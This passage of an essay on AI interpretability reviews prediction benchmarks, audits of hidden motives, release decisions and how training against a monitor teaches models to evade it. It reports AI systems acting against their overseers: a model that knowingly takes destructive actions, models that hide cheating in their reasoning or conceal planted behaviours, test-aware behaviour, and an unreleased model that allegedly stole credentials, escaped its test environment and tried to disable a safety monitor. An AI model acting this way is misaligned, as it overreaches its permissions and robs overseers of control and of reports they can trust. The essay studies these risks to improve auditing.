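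*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that by November 2025, entrants in a contest based on the benchmark had improved the results in both halves. Combining several methods helped them find circuits, and more flexible, non-linear methods helped them locate concepts. But a method that is flexible enough could seem to find a concept that the model doesn't use. In 2025 Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, such a method can match any network to any algorithm.

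Orgad and colleagues cite AxBench, a benchmark also from 2025, as evidence that prompting and further training steer models better than interpretability methods do. This counts against interpretability methods as practical tools, but it is weak evidence about understanding, because anyone can get a model to write about bridges by asking, without knowing how the model does it.

### Predicting decisions from internals

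*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested prediction directly, using 720 small language models trained to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. In one scenario, the model decides whether to violate a safety policy, based on ten facts such as the level of oversight, whether logging is on and how risky the request is. A rule might use only three of these facts. For example, the model might say yes when oversight is low, logging is off and the risk is above 70 out of 100.

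An AI predictor receives ten of the model's decisions and predicts 90 others. Some predictors also receive the output of one interpretability tool for the same ten cases.

A tool can look useful in such a test merely because nobody thought to ask the model for its reasons. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained some models to state their true rule, some to state a false one and some to give no reason. They also proved a limit on how much a tool can help the best possible predictor:

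gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

Here I is the information the tool adds about the model's decision, beyond what the predictor already knows from the ten decisions, the stated reason and the new case. It is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. If I is 0.02, the tool can raise accuracy by at most √0.01 = 0.1, or ten percentage points. If the tool adds no information, both I and the gain are zero.

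The predictors were right this often, in per cent, with a margin of error of about two points:

| What the predictor received | Model gives no reason | Model gives its true rule | Model gives a false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Also the model's stated reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Also gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Also relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
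| Also sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Also circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the models explained themselves honestly, asking them worked best. Otherwise, only *gradients* and *relevance patching* helped reliably. Both estimate how strongly each part of the input affects the answer.

The other tools seem to have described the input rather than the decision. A tool may show that the model has detected that logging is off, but to predict its behaviour, people need to know whether that affects its decision. In one scenario, Zhong and colleagues scored how prominent each fact was in each tool's output. Whether the rule used a fact accounted for an extra 56% of the variation in those scores with relevance patching, but about 2% at most with the tools that didn't use gradients.

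More complicated rules were much harder to predict. When the rule used two facts and the model gave no reason, relevance patching raised accuracy from 83.9% to 90.4%. With four facts, patching raised accuracy only from 57.2% to 60.8%, not far above guessing. Patching was still much better at showing which four facts mattered, but the predictor couldn't work out how the model combined them. An agent's decision to work around a monitor could depend on far more than four facts.

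Zhong and colleagues also tested whether AI could improve the method. An AI agent tried 78 versions of the predictor in about 25 hours for around $600. The best version scored one or two points higher than relevance patching, a difference mostly within the margin of error. This one attempt gives little reason to hope that AI will quickly speed up efforts to explain AI.

The models had only two billion parameters, and each predictor received the output of a single tool. The sparse autoencoders were also trained on the model before the researchers trained the rules into it, so they may have lacked features for those rules. These results may underestimate what the same tools could do with more preparation. On the other hand, the study had ten labelled facts to work with, which researchers would not have for a real model.

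*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest, announced in July 2026, that uses harder problems and stronger models. Entrants predict whether a model that has solved an olympiad maths problem will still be right when the problem changes. For instance, one problem gives the lengths of a triangle's sides, and the organisers can generate any number of versions with different lengths. A model that has learned the method should solve them, while a model that relied on a shortcut may fail.

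The organisers tried two simple methods on a model with eight billion parameters. A probe of its activations predicted the outcome correctly up to 58% of the time, and a classifier based on the model's confidence as it reasoned did so up to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probe's margin of error is 7.5 points, so it may have done barely better than guessing. The model's confidence can help predict whether an answer is reliable, but it doesn't explain how the model reached that answer.

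The final test uses 30 unpublished problems and at least eight models, which gives at least 240 cases. With 240 independent cases, a guesser would usually score between 44% and 56%. But several cases share each problem, so luck could produce a wider range of scores. Entrants may also use the models' behaviour as evidence, so a high score will suggest better understanding only if it is clearly higher than the best score achieved using behaviour alone.

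### Audits that can fail

The low success rate in Anthropic's auditing game comes from a single model with one hidden motive. *AuditBench* (2026) is broader, with 56 models that have various hidden behaviours and were trained in different ways not to confess them. An AI investigator did best with tools limited to conversation with the model, especially those that use other models to write a wide range of prompts. Some tools that performed well on their own didn't help the investigator. Interpretability tools helped in some cases, but an auditor can succeed without understanding anything about the model's internals. A useful indicator is therefore how much more often auditors succeed with interpretability tools than with the best conversational ones.

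The investigator found hidden behaviours more easily when models had learned them from synthetic documents than when they had learned them from demonstrations. Anthropic's game relied partly on synthetic documents, so even its 12–15% might be higher than auditors would achieve on other hidden motives.

False alarms make an audit less useful. Suppose that one model in 100 has a dangerous hidden motive, and an auditor catches 90% of those models but wrongly accuses 5% of the others. Among 1,000 models, the auditor would make nine correct accusations and about 50 false ones. A good test of auditing therefore needs to include some models with no planted flaw, so that false alarms can be counted.

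Outsiders often lack the access to run such audits with interpretability tools. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access through an *API*, which let it send text to the model and receive replies. METR could also see the model's reasoning, and Anthropic provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and gave an interview. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) again relied on API access and information from Anthropic. The company could edit the summary before METR approved it.

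### Whether findings change a release

A developer that trusts its interpretability tools should sometimes act on their unfavorable results. Orgad and colleagues count an insight as leading to action only if people make a decision they would not otherwise have made.

Anthropic based its best-known decisions in 2026 on capabilities and test incidents rather than on an understanding of its models' internals. In April, it kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's "large increase in capabilities". By the time it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it had raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of incidents in cybersecurity tests.

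In other cases, Anthropic released a model despite finding something worrying inside it. Its June system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. According to Anthropic's interpretability analyses, the model is aware that these actions are transgressive while it takes them.

Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, gave more signs of recognising tests than earlier models had. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of its audit transcripts, investigators with interpretability tools found evidence that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Readers therefore can't tell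 how far, or even in which direction, to adjust the other test results.

These findings may still have had an effect. Anthropic could have changed its training or relied more on other safeguards, and a reassuring finding can also affect a decision by allowing a release to go ahead. Outsiders could judge this better if a company announced in advance which findings would stop a release. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls Anthropic's risk assessments "a function of vibes", though usually good ones, and asks what result on the biology tests would have triggered the next threshold. Readings of a model's internals need such thresholds too.

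Setting these indicators is difficult because the tools are incomplete. Anthropic's definition of misalignment, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, depends on what a reasonable person would think with full understanding, perhaps gained from "powerful interpretability tools that may not currently exist". The definition also allows for misaligned computation that nobody can observe. Finding no misalignment with today's tools therefore can't show that a model meets Anthropic's own standard.

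Both leading developers may soon face harder decisions about releasing models. *AI“奥本海默”时刻* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huxiu, cites interviews with more than 20 OpenAI and Anthropic insiders, who describe a debate over whether to release their strongest models at all. The reported reasons again concern the models' behaviour. One unreleased Anthropic model allegedly stole credentials, broke out of its test environment and tried to turn off a safety monitor.

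Amodei has said that Anthropic could extend its delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). An extension would count for this indicator only if it resulted from something researchers found inside a model.

### When developers train against a measure

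The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. Interpretability measures have the same problem, because training changes what they measure.

Suppose a tool catches 80% of deceptive models and raises no false alarms. A developer trains 100 versions of a model, 20 of which are deceptive, and the tool flags 16. If the developer discards those 16, only four of the remaining 84 are deceptive, or about 5%. But discarding models is expensive. Suppose the developer instead trains the flagged versions until the tool stops flagging them, and half become honest while half learn to evade it. Now 12 of the 100 are deceptive and the tool flags none of them. The number of flagged models has fallen by 16, but only eight models have become honest, so half of the apparent improvement is false.

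When OpenAI penalised signs of cheating in a model's written reasoning, the model learned to hide them. This risk grows as models gain more control over what they write. Huxiu reports that GPT-6 Astra could control its reasoning text as instructed in 60.9% of tests, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A good monitorability score is therefore weaker evidence for Astra than it would have been for Sol. *AuditBench* found a similar effect in audits, where hidden behaviours were harder to find in models that had been better trained not to confess them.

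Researchers can also weaken a measure without training a model against it, by adjusting their methods until they do well on a familiar benchmark. Štefánik and colleagues try to prevent this by keeping the test problems private, limiting the number of submissions and running submissions offline. Auditors similarly need new kinds of planted flaws that their toolmakers haven't seen. A developer could also reserve at least one measure for checking finished models and never use it in training. But if the developer retrains every model that fails, the reserved measure will gradually become less reliable too.

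### Updating on two readings from 2027

How much should a good result change someone's mind? Bayes' rule gives the answer:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the reading if opacity is temporary) / (chance of the reading if it is lasting)

Start from even odds, or 1 to 1, as a neutral starting point. Then take two results that researchers might publish in 2027. The likelihoods are illustrative:

- **Prediction:** a method that reads a frontier model's internals beats the best prediction from behaviour by at least 15 percentage points in new situations. The chance of this is 40% if opacity is temporary and 10% if it is lasting.
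- **Audit:** an AI auditor with no training data finds an unfamiliar hidden motive in at least half of its attempts, and does much better with interpretability tools than without them. The chance is 45% if opacity is temporary and 15% if it is lasting.

The prediction result multiplies the odds that opacity is temporary by 0.40/0.10 = 4, and the audit result multiplies them by 0.45/0.15 = 3. If both happen and are independent, even odds become 12 to 1, a probability of 12/13, or about 92%.

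If neither result appears by the end of 2027, the odds fall to (0.60/0.90) × (0.55/0.85) = 0.43 to 1, a probability of 30%. Two failures change the odds less than two successes would, because both results could easily fail to appear by then even if people do understand these models by 2035.

But the two results probably wouldn't be independent. The same new tool might produce both, or the same company might run both tests with the same blind spot. Suppose that once the prediction result has appeared, the chance of the audit result rises to 80% if opacity is temporary and 60% if it is lasting. The audit result then multiplies the odds by only 0.80/0.60 = 1.33. Together the two results give odds of 5.3 to 1, or 84%. The overall chance of each result is the same as before, and only the connection between them has changed:

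| Results in 2027 | Probability of temporary opacity if independent | Probability if connected |
|---|---|---|
| Both appear | 92% | 84% |
| Only the prediction result | 72% | 67% |
| Only the audit result | 67% | 59% |
| Neither appears | 30% | 37% |

The connection weakens the evidence from two failures as well as from two successes, because two results with the same cause are little more informative than one. If the audit always succeeded or failed together with the prediction, it would add nothing, and two successes would give only the 80% that the prediction gives alone. Similarly, a fall in monitorability and a rise in what models can do without writing out their reasoning are largely the same piece of bad news.

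Selective publication also weakens good news. Suppose a company runs several prediction tests and publishes only the best. The chance of seeing the prediction result might then rise from 40% to 50% if opacity is temporary, but double from 10% to 20% if it is lasting, because more tests mean more chances of a lucky success. The result would then multiply the odds that opacity is temporary by 2.5 instead of 4. Starting from even odds, that gives a probability of 71% instead of 80%. Companies can avoid this problem by announcing each test before they run it and publishing every result.
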